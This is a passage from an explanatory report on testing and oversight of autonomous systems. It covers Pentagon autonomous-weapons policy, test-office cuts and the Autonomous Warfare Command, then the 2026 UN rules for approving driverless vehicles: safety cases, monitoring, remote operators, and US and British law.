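For systems already in service, the guidebook recommends continuous monitoring, regular trials in realistic scenarios, and "red teams" that try to make the system fail. Under the manual, testers also support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode. Going back to an earlier version only works if someone has kept it and it still suits the current mission.

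The guidebook covers the dangers of learning, but it also lists failing to use learning where it would have helped as a risk. A weapon that always responds the same way gives an enemy time to work out how to beat it.

### A smaller test office with more to do

The operational test office approves test plans for major programmes and judges whether the trials were realistic. It is independent of the people who want the weapon to pass. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. Liang reports that the 2027 budget request would reduce its funding by two-thirds. The armed services have their own agencies to run the trials, so the cuts don't stop testing directly, but they leave fewer people to review it independently.

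Congress may give the office more work. A Senate committee approved a bill in June 2026 that would write the directive's reviews into law, require autonomous weapons to keep records of how they selected targets, and set up a central record of failures and near misses. The House committee's version was less specific and left more to the Pentagon. Neither version had passed Congress when Liang wrote that summer.

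The Navy's trials have produced incidents that would have belonged in a shared record of near misses. In a test off California in 2025, one drone boat stalled and another ran into it and over its deck, Reuters reported that August. In an earlier incident, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. Tests are meant to find such faults, and both incidents happened before the boats were used in a war. The collision also shows that a stopped boat is in a minimal risk condition only if the boats around it detect it.

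*Safe and Effective* (2025), a study from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, found problems that more staff alone wouldn't solve. It recommended that programmes share validated simulation tools instead of each building their own, and that contracts require developers to disclose which parts of a system use AI. Without such disclosure, testers may face "hidden AI" that they don't know to test. The study also recommended turning principles such as fairness into quantities that testers can measure.

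### The argument over definitions

The Pentagon's descriptions of its policy don't always match the directive. In 2026 an official told NOTUS that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator "has always been in the loop". The 2023 text doesn't use that phrase, and it explicitly allows weapons that select and engage targets with no further operator input. "In the loop" normally means that an operator approves each attack, not just that an operator decides to switch the weapon on.

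The directive's central phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment", is vague too. The Senate bill is meant to make it more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control.

This wording also matters in contracts. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered a policy under which AI suppliers must accept "any lawful use" of their models. In February and March, Liang reports, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop contract terms that barred using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance inside the United States. A drone that attacks unless someone vetoes is autonomous under the directive, but a supplier and a general could disagree about whether it is "fully" autonomous, and therefore whether such a ban covers it.

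Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions rather than replacing them. CNAS would rely on them less, at least for testing, and proposes identifying systems by the features that make them hard to test and maintain. A list of those features would cover the unarmed van with a self-taught planner, which the directive doesn't, and might leave out an old missile whose simple automation testers already understand. The list wouldn't settle who should authorise an attack, so the military would still need a definition for that.

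### The Autonomous Warfare Command and the case for speed

In the summer of 2026, Hegseth also created a manager for unmanned systems who reports directly to senior leadership (Williams, 2026, *Under new management*). On 30 September he announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Myers and Tucker (2026) reported two weeks later, in *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*, that each service is to set up its own component of the command.

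An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November sets 1 October 2027 as the date for a first working version of the Autonomous Warfare Command, and the name of a proposed commander is due to reach the president by 7 January. Vincent (2026) notes in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that a new combatant command needs legislation. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate existing powers if Congress doesn't act.

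The planners want large numbers of cheap drones quickly. Hegseth compared them to the longbow, which the English used to beat heavily armoured French troops at Agincourt in 1415. In war, unlike on a test range, waiting is dangerous, because soldiers without a defence against drones remain exposed while officials review one. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a separate memo that aims to speed up the Pentagon's historically slow approvals for counter-drone weapons. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on this technology may be out of date within six months.

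Some of the delay looks avoidable. The guidebook itself warns that excessive or outdated testing adds cost and delay. CNAS recommends revising range safety rules to suit vehicles with nobody on board, since losing one in a test costs money but kills no crew. Cheap drones are also easier to test in quantity. At an assumed $2,000 each, destroying a drone in every one of 299 trials would cost about $600,000, compared with $299 million for the same trials with a million-dollar missile.

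Using more drones also increases the expected number of mistaken attacks. If one drone in 1,000 attacks the wrong target, a force that uses 10,000 should expect ten such attacks. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worries that the Pentagon will move too fast to think through the consequences, and that taking people out of the decision to kill makes it easier to go to war. Testing can't resolve the second concern, which applies even to weapons that work perfectly.

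Horowitz is less worried about the rewrite of the directive. He told NOTUS that he trusts the military to put reliability first in the weapons it deploys, though he would like Congress to pass a law protecting the human role. His trust is partly justified, because commanders don't want drones that attack their own side. But they learn about reliability largely from tests, and they can't avoid faults that nobody has looked for.

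The new command would not by itself remove existing checks. The 2023 directive's testing requirements apply whichever buying process a weapon goes through. A drone that selects its own targets also needs the second senior review before operational use, unless it is exempt or has a waiver. The version of the directive ordered in June could change that, as could heavier use of the waiver, which needs only one official's signature.

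## How self-driving vehicles are approved for public roads

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle rules adopted the first worldwide rules for driverless vehicles on public roads. The rules consist of two texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR No. 26) and UN Regulation No. 185. Both apply to automated driving systems, which perform the whole dynamic driving task, whereas the older Regulation No. 157 covers only lane keeping on motorways. The two new texts have largely the same technical requirements but belong to different treaties.

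### Which countries have to follow the rules

| | GTR No. 26 | UN Regulation No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1998 Agreement | 1958 Agreement |
| Members include | United States, China, European Union, Japan, Britain | European Union, Japan, Britain |
| What members do | Decide how much of the text to put into national law | Recognise each other's approvals |
| When it takes effect | When a country adopts it nationally | Around the end of January 2027, unless too many members object |

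The GTR doesn't make any vehicle legal or illegal by itself. Members should start a national process to adopt all or part of it, and a member that can't do so must explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026). *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, an analysis of the draft by the law firm Sidley, says the United States almost certainly won't copy the text into its own regulations. China's delegate told a UN meeting in January that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions, according to *ADS* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

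Sources differ on when Regulation No. 185 takes effect. In *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, UN News expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. But the United Nations (2026) sent members a formal notice on 30 July giving them six months to object. The regulation takes effect after those six months unless more than a fifth of members object, and a country that objects doesn't have to apply it. The regulation covers cars, buses and goods vehicles, so a delivery van would need to meet it in countries that require this approval.

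Neither text sorts vehicles by SAE level. *The UN GTR for ADS*, an article from the vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that they distinguish features that need a fallback user, who must take over on request, from features that don't. The first kind resembles Level 3, and the second resembles Levels 4 and 5. AAMVA (2026), an association of the officials who register vehicles and license drivers in North America, wanted authorities to assign each system an official SAE level and record it in a worldwide registry. This would conflict with SAE's view that no set of tests can determine a level.

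### What the manufacturer supplies and the assessor checks

| The manufacturer supplies | What this means for the van | What the assessor does |
|---|---|---|
| A safety management system | Company procedures for finding and correcting hazards, from design until the last van retires | Audits the company |
| Test evidence | Results from simulation, a track and real roads | Judges whether the tests are credible and can run others |
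| A safety case | A structured argument that the van poses no unreasonable risk | Examines the claims and can ask for more evidence |
| Monitoring and reporting | Records of how the vans perform in service | Reviews the reports and follows up on problems |

An audit of the safety management system examines the company rather than the vehicle. The assessor checks, for example, that the safety policy sets out who is responsible for what. How much such a check proves depends on its wording. A proposal for the official guidance, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, would remove the expectation that a company actively develop its staff's competence, and the assessor would check only that the company has training plans and maintains them. A company could then pass this check even if none of its staff could recognise an unsafe detour.

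The manufacturer must state what each set of simulation tools can model and what its limits are. Assessors can judge coverage by which surroundings, vehicle skills, scenario types and traffic rules the tests include. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a European Commission proposal for the guidance states that none of these measures is enough alone. The proposal also calls for user tests to include people other than engineers.

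Assessors can run confirmatory tests in simulation, on a track or on the road, including tests outside the operational design domain. A few tests give little information about how often the van fails, but they can show whether the safety case describes the van accurately. If the manufacturer states that the van stops 10 metres before a barrier and a test shows a different distance, the assessor has reason to doubt the other figures too.

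Every vehicle also needs a data recorder. Late amendments to the GTR require it to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after, according to GlobalAutoRegs. These images would help explain a sudden swerve. But if the van took a detour and hit a cyclist three minutes later, they wouldn't show the barrier that made it change its route. To investigate the detour, the company would need to keep its own log of the planner's decisions.

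### A safety case for the van's detour

A safety case consists of claims, evidence, and arguments that connect each claim to the evidence. A good one also lists what the evidence doesn't cover. In the invented fragment below, the main claim is that the van can take a detour around a closed street without a person's approval and without adding unreasonable risk.

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Gap |
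|---|---|---|---|
| The van recognises that a street is closed | The trials include the kinds of closure found on its routes | 299 closures, none missed | Police officers without barriers closed only 12 of them |
| The detour stays within the operational design domain | A checker rejects any plan that uses a road outside it | 10,000 simulated detours, none outside | The planner and the checker use the same map |
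| The van drives as safely on detours as on its usual routes | The driving software is the same, and so are the types of road | Crash and near-miss records for both | Only 3% of the miles come from detours |
| If there is no suitable detour, the van stops safely | It can reach a minimal risk condition by itself | 60 stops on a track | Someone in the control room answered every time |

By the zero-failure formula, the 299 trials support a failure rate below 1%, but the 12 trials in which police officers closed a street support, on their own, only a rate below about 22%. If officers often close streets on the van's routes, the assessor could ask for more of these trials or require the company to restrict where the van operates until it has run them.

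The gap in the second row is harder to close with more tests, because any error in the map affects both the planner and the checker. The company needs a different kind of evidence, such as a survey of the area or a comparison with an independent map.

The assessor also has to look for missing claims. This fragment doesn't cover a legal, collision-free detour that takes the van past a school as the children leave. The manufacturer may have considered this and judged the risk small, or may not have thought of it. An assessor can't tell which unless the safety case explains how the manufacturer searched for hazards.

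### Which decisions the rules cover

The UN rules, like SAE's standard, exclude route choice from the dynamic driving task. They therefore don't distinguish between detours a person approves, can veto or never hears about, though they do cover how the van drives on the detour.

The UN texts treat normal driving, critical situations and failures separately. In normal traffic, the vehicle must obey the traffic rules and not unreasonably disrupt other road users. The draft text quoted by Sidley also requires that "the driving behaviour of the ADS [automated driving system] shall not cause a collision". In a critical situation, where a collision is unavoidable, the system must try to make it less severe. After a failure, it may continue on a backup component, switch off some functions or bring the vehicle to a stop. The UN texts call this stop a "mitigated risk condition", their name for a minimal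 risk condition.

These requirements contain no numerical pass mark. The overall standard is a competent and careful human driver, and the manufacturer explains how it applies that standard. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the manufacturer can model how such a driver would react or define the behaviour it expects in each situation, and the guidance doesn't treat either approach as better.

The rules come closest to covering re-routing where they deal with instructions from someone in authority. Under a British proposal for the guidance, a system needs a strategy for responding to instructions from police officers and other "road safety agents", such as to pull over or avoid a specific road. The manufacturer may rely on remote staff for this, or let the officer drive the vehicle away. Such a strategy has to handle cases like that of a Waymo car that tried to pass a rolling police road block.

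The duties of remote staff are less settled. A British paper of October 2026 sorts remote support into four kinds:

- remote termination, which disables the automated driving until someone lifts the order
- remote fleet management, in which a person observes the vehicles without driving them
- remote assistance, in which a person gives information while the system drives
- remote driving

The paper also suggests requirements for what a vehicle should do when it expects remote support and gets none. Waymo's cars had a similar problem in the San Francisco power cut.

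### Getting a stopped vehicle moving again

Some national rules require a person's approval after a vehicle has stopped itself. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) compares the rules in the European Union, Germany and Switzerland. EU rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave its minimal risk condition only after the vehicle's own checks, an operator, or both have confirmed that the cause is gone. The German and Swiss rules amount to management by consent, because a remote operator checks and accepts the manoeuvre the vehicle proposes, or picks one of several.

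Whether a detour needs approval can therefore depend on whether the van stopped first. If the van sees the barrier early and turns into the next street, nobody has to approve the turn. If it stops at the barrier because it can't find a way round, an operator may have to approve the manoeuvre that gets it moving. A company with a small control room could be tempted to tune its planner to avoid stopping, even where stopping would be more cautious. Testers should look for this by checking whether the van stops less often after a change in staffing or software.

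Kröger and Brettin collected nearly 30 reasons for such a stop, including sudden ice, a lost radio connection and a passenger's misbehaviour. They found no detailed rules for what should happen next, especially when the vehicle is only partly working. Letting it drive on to a car park might still be safer than leaving it on a narrow hard shoulder. The operator has to decide this after having had little to do for a while, perhaps with poor data and several other vehicles waiting. Kröger and Brettin consider mistakes likely, though less so as operators gain experience.

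A vehicle can also stop in a dangerous place. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) proposed clarifying that systems with and without a fallback user must both aim for a safe location after leaving their operational design domain. The drafting group postponed the question of a stopped vehicle whose position contributes to a collision.

### Monitoring and updates after approval

Manufacturers have to monitor their vehicles in service, investigate safety problems and report them to the authorities. Monitoring can reveal rare situations that the approval tests missed, or show that an update has made a vehicle worse. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes the aim of monitoring as an early warning when a vehicle no longer behaves as expected from the assessment it passed.

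Crashes are too rare to give an early warning, so companies also track signs of danger such as driving too close to the car ahead. The European Commission tested these kinds of indicators on US recordings that include 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The indicator based on distance to the vehicle ahead rated a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving 88.3% of the time.

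Such an indicator still raises many false alarms. With that score, an alarm threshold could catch 80% of crashes while wrongly flagging 20% of normal trips. In 10,000 trips with 10 crashes, it would flag 8 of the crashes and 1,998 normal trips. A company could use the indicator to see whether its whole fleet is getting worse, but not to decide whether one van drove badly. Distance to the car ahead also doesn't measure whether a van chose a bad street. To check that, the company might count how many detours end at a second closure.

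The definition of a reportable problem matters as much as the choice of indicator. SAE proposed guidance that would treat a performance weakness as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. A van that enters an empty construction zone once a year might not qualify, while a fleet that does so every week probably would. The result depends on how the company estimates the severity of an event in which nobody was hurt.

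A vehicle's approval may stop being valid after its software is updated. UN Regulation No. 156 covers how manufacturers manage updates, but the working group on automated driving still lists the thresholds for system updates among its future tasks. The Netherlands has proposed that authorities check how a company collects data, trains its AI models and controls changes to them, so that the company doesn't need a new approval for each updated model. This would let companies correct faults faster. But a sound process can still produce a bad planner, and the authority would depend heavily on the company's own tests and on monitoring to detect one.

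### The United States and Britain

In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and no federal authority approves a model before it goes on sale. The law requires these standards to be specific and objective. No federal standard covers automated driving itself, so a company doesn't have to show the federal government that its van can handle a closed street. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research; Request for Comment* (2025) describes a study of how 81 existing standards apply to new designs, including vehicles with automated driving systems.

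Federal supervision therefore comes mostly after release, through crash reports, investigations and recalls. In 2026 NHTSA sought to renew its crash reporting rules for three years, streamlining them and focusing more on information critical to safety. Like crash rates, crash reports miss bad plans that don't lead to a crash.

NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and work zones. It opened a consultation on 31 July 2026 that is due to run for a year. In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February, would expand NHTSA's powers and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

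For now, states control much of the access to their roads. California requires permits and can restrict them. A state law passed in 2024 and due to apply from July 2026 allows police to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule. It also lets emergency officials mark an area on the map, after which the company has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. Vehicles covered by the law must therefore be able to change their plans on outside instructions, and testers need to check what happens to a vehicle already inside the area.

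Britain requires self-driving vehicles to be authorised in advance. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person controlling it or monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. A test car with a safety driver ready to grab the wheel doesn't meet this standard. A dispatcher who can cancel a detour probably isn't monitoring the vehicle in this sense, because changing the route isn't an immediate intervention in the driving.

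The Act makes a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. If nobody on board could take over during a journey, a licensed operator must also oversee the vehicle. Ministers must write safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for roads in Great Britain to be safer than they would be without these vehicles. The second aim covers the whole road network, so vehicles that drive carefully but regularly block junctions could still fall short of it.

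### The dispute over safety cases

The UN rules rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring than on fixed pass-or-fail tests. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted the rules explained this to other delegates in March, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*.

The main reason for this approach is that no regulation can list every situation on an open road. Engineers may also tune a vehicle to a published test. If every van had to stop for the same orange barrier on the same track, manufacturers would make sure their vans did, and a van that failed to recognise a row of cones could still pass. A safety case has to explain why the tests are enough for the places where the vehicle will drive. Siddartha Khastgir, a safety researcher quoted in the University of Warwick's *First-ever global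 rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), welcomed rules that don't depend on a particular technology or use.

Critics object that the manufacturer has too much control over the safety argument. In comments on earlier draft European Union rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a campaign group, wanted regulators to set the acceptable level of safety and manufacturers to show that they meet it. The engineering paper *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* says that a trustworthy safety case needs good reference values to compare results with, but leaves open how to establish them.

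Two safety cases are hard to compare without common reference values. Suppose one company shows that its vans have 20% fewer injury crashes than local drivers, and another shows that its vans avoid 95% of the simulated collisions that an attentive driver would avoid. Both results may be accurate, but a city choosing between the fleets couldn't use them to tell which is safer.

Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) contrast metrics and checklists with precise definitions of "safety" and "risk". Either approach could make the law more predictable for companies. A definition can apply to situations that no checklist includes, but people can still disagree about whether a particular vehicle meets it.

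Outsiders also have trouble checking safety cases they don't have access to. AAMVA supports safety cases but wants independent experts to review them and companies to publish summaries, with trade secrets removed. End-to-end systems, which drive with a single trained network, would be harder to review. Japan has asked the UN working group to consider them separately because it can be difficult to reproduce their decisions or find the cause of a crash.

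A British review of UN Regulation No. 185 in September 2026 found that some requirements had no specific instructions for assessing them, and some instructions had no matching requirement. Two approval authorities could therefore assess the same van differently. Because an approval from one authority counts in other countries, a company might apply wherever it expects the easiest assessment.

The critics are right that a safety case is a weak substitute for common minimum tests in well-known situations. Regulators could require every vehicle to stop for a school bus, stay out of a closed street and cope when its control room doesn't respond, and use the safety case for situations that nobody can list. These tests wouldn't prove that a vehicle is safe, but failures would be easy to understand and compare.

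The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, supports the new rules but regards them as a beginning. In the FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), its advocacy director, Stefano Ammirati, argues that the rules don't definitively validate the technology and that the real test will be experience on the road. He also wants the fallback user's duties to be clear and the same everywhere, and opposes shifting responsibility to that person while the system is driving.

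Revisions to Regulation No. 185 are already under way. The working group's second phase starts with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and its topics include remote assistance, safety cases and end-to-end AI. The group expects to draft the first amendments by January 2028 and the last by January 2029, GlobalAutoRegs reports. Guidance on interpreting the current text is due for adoption in March 2027, about two months after the regulation is likely to take effect, so the first assessors may have to work from a draft.
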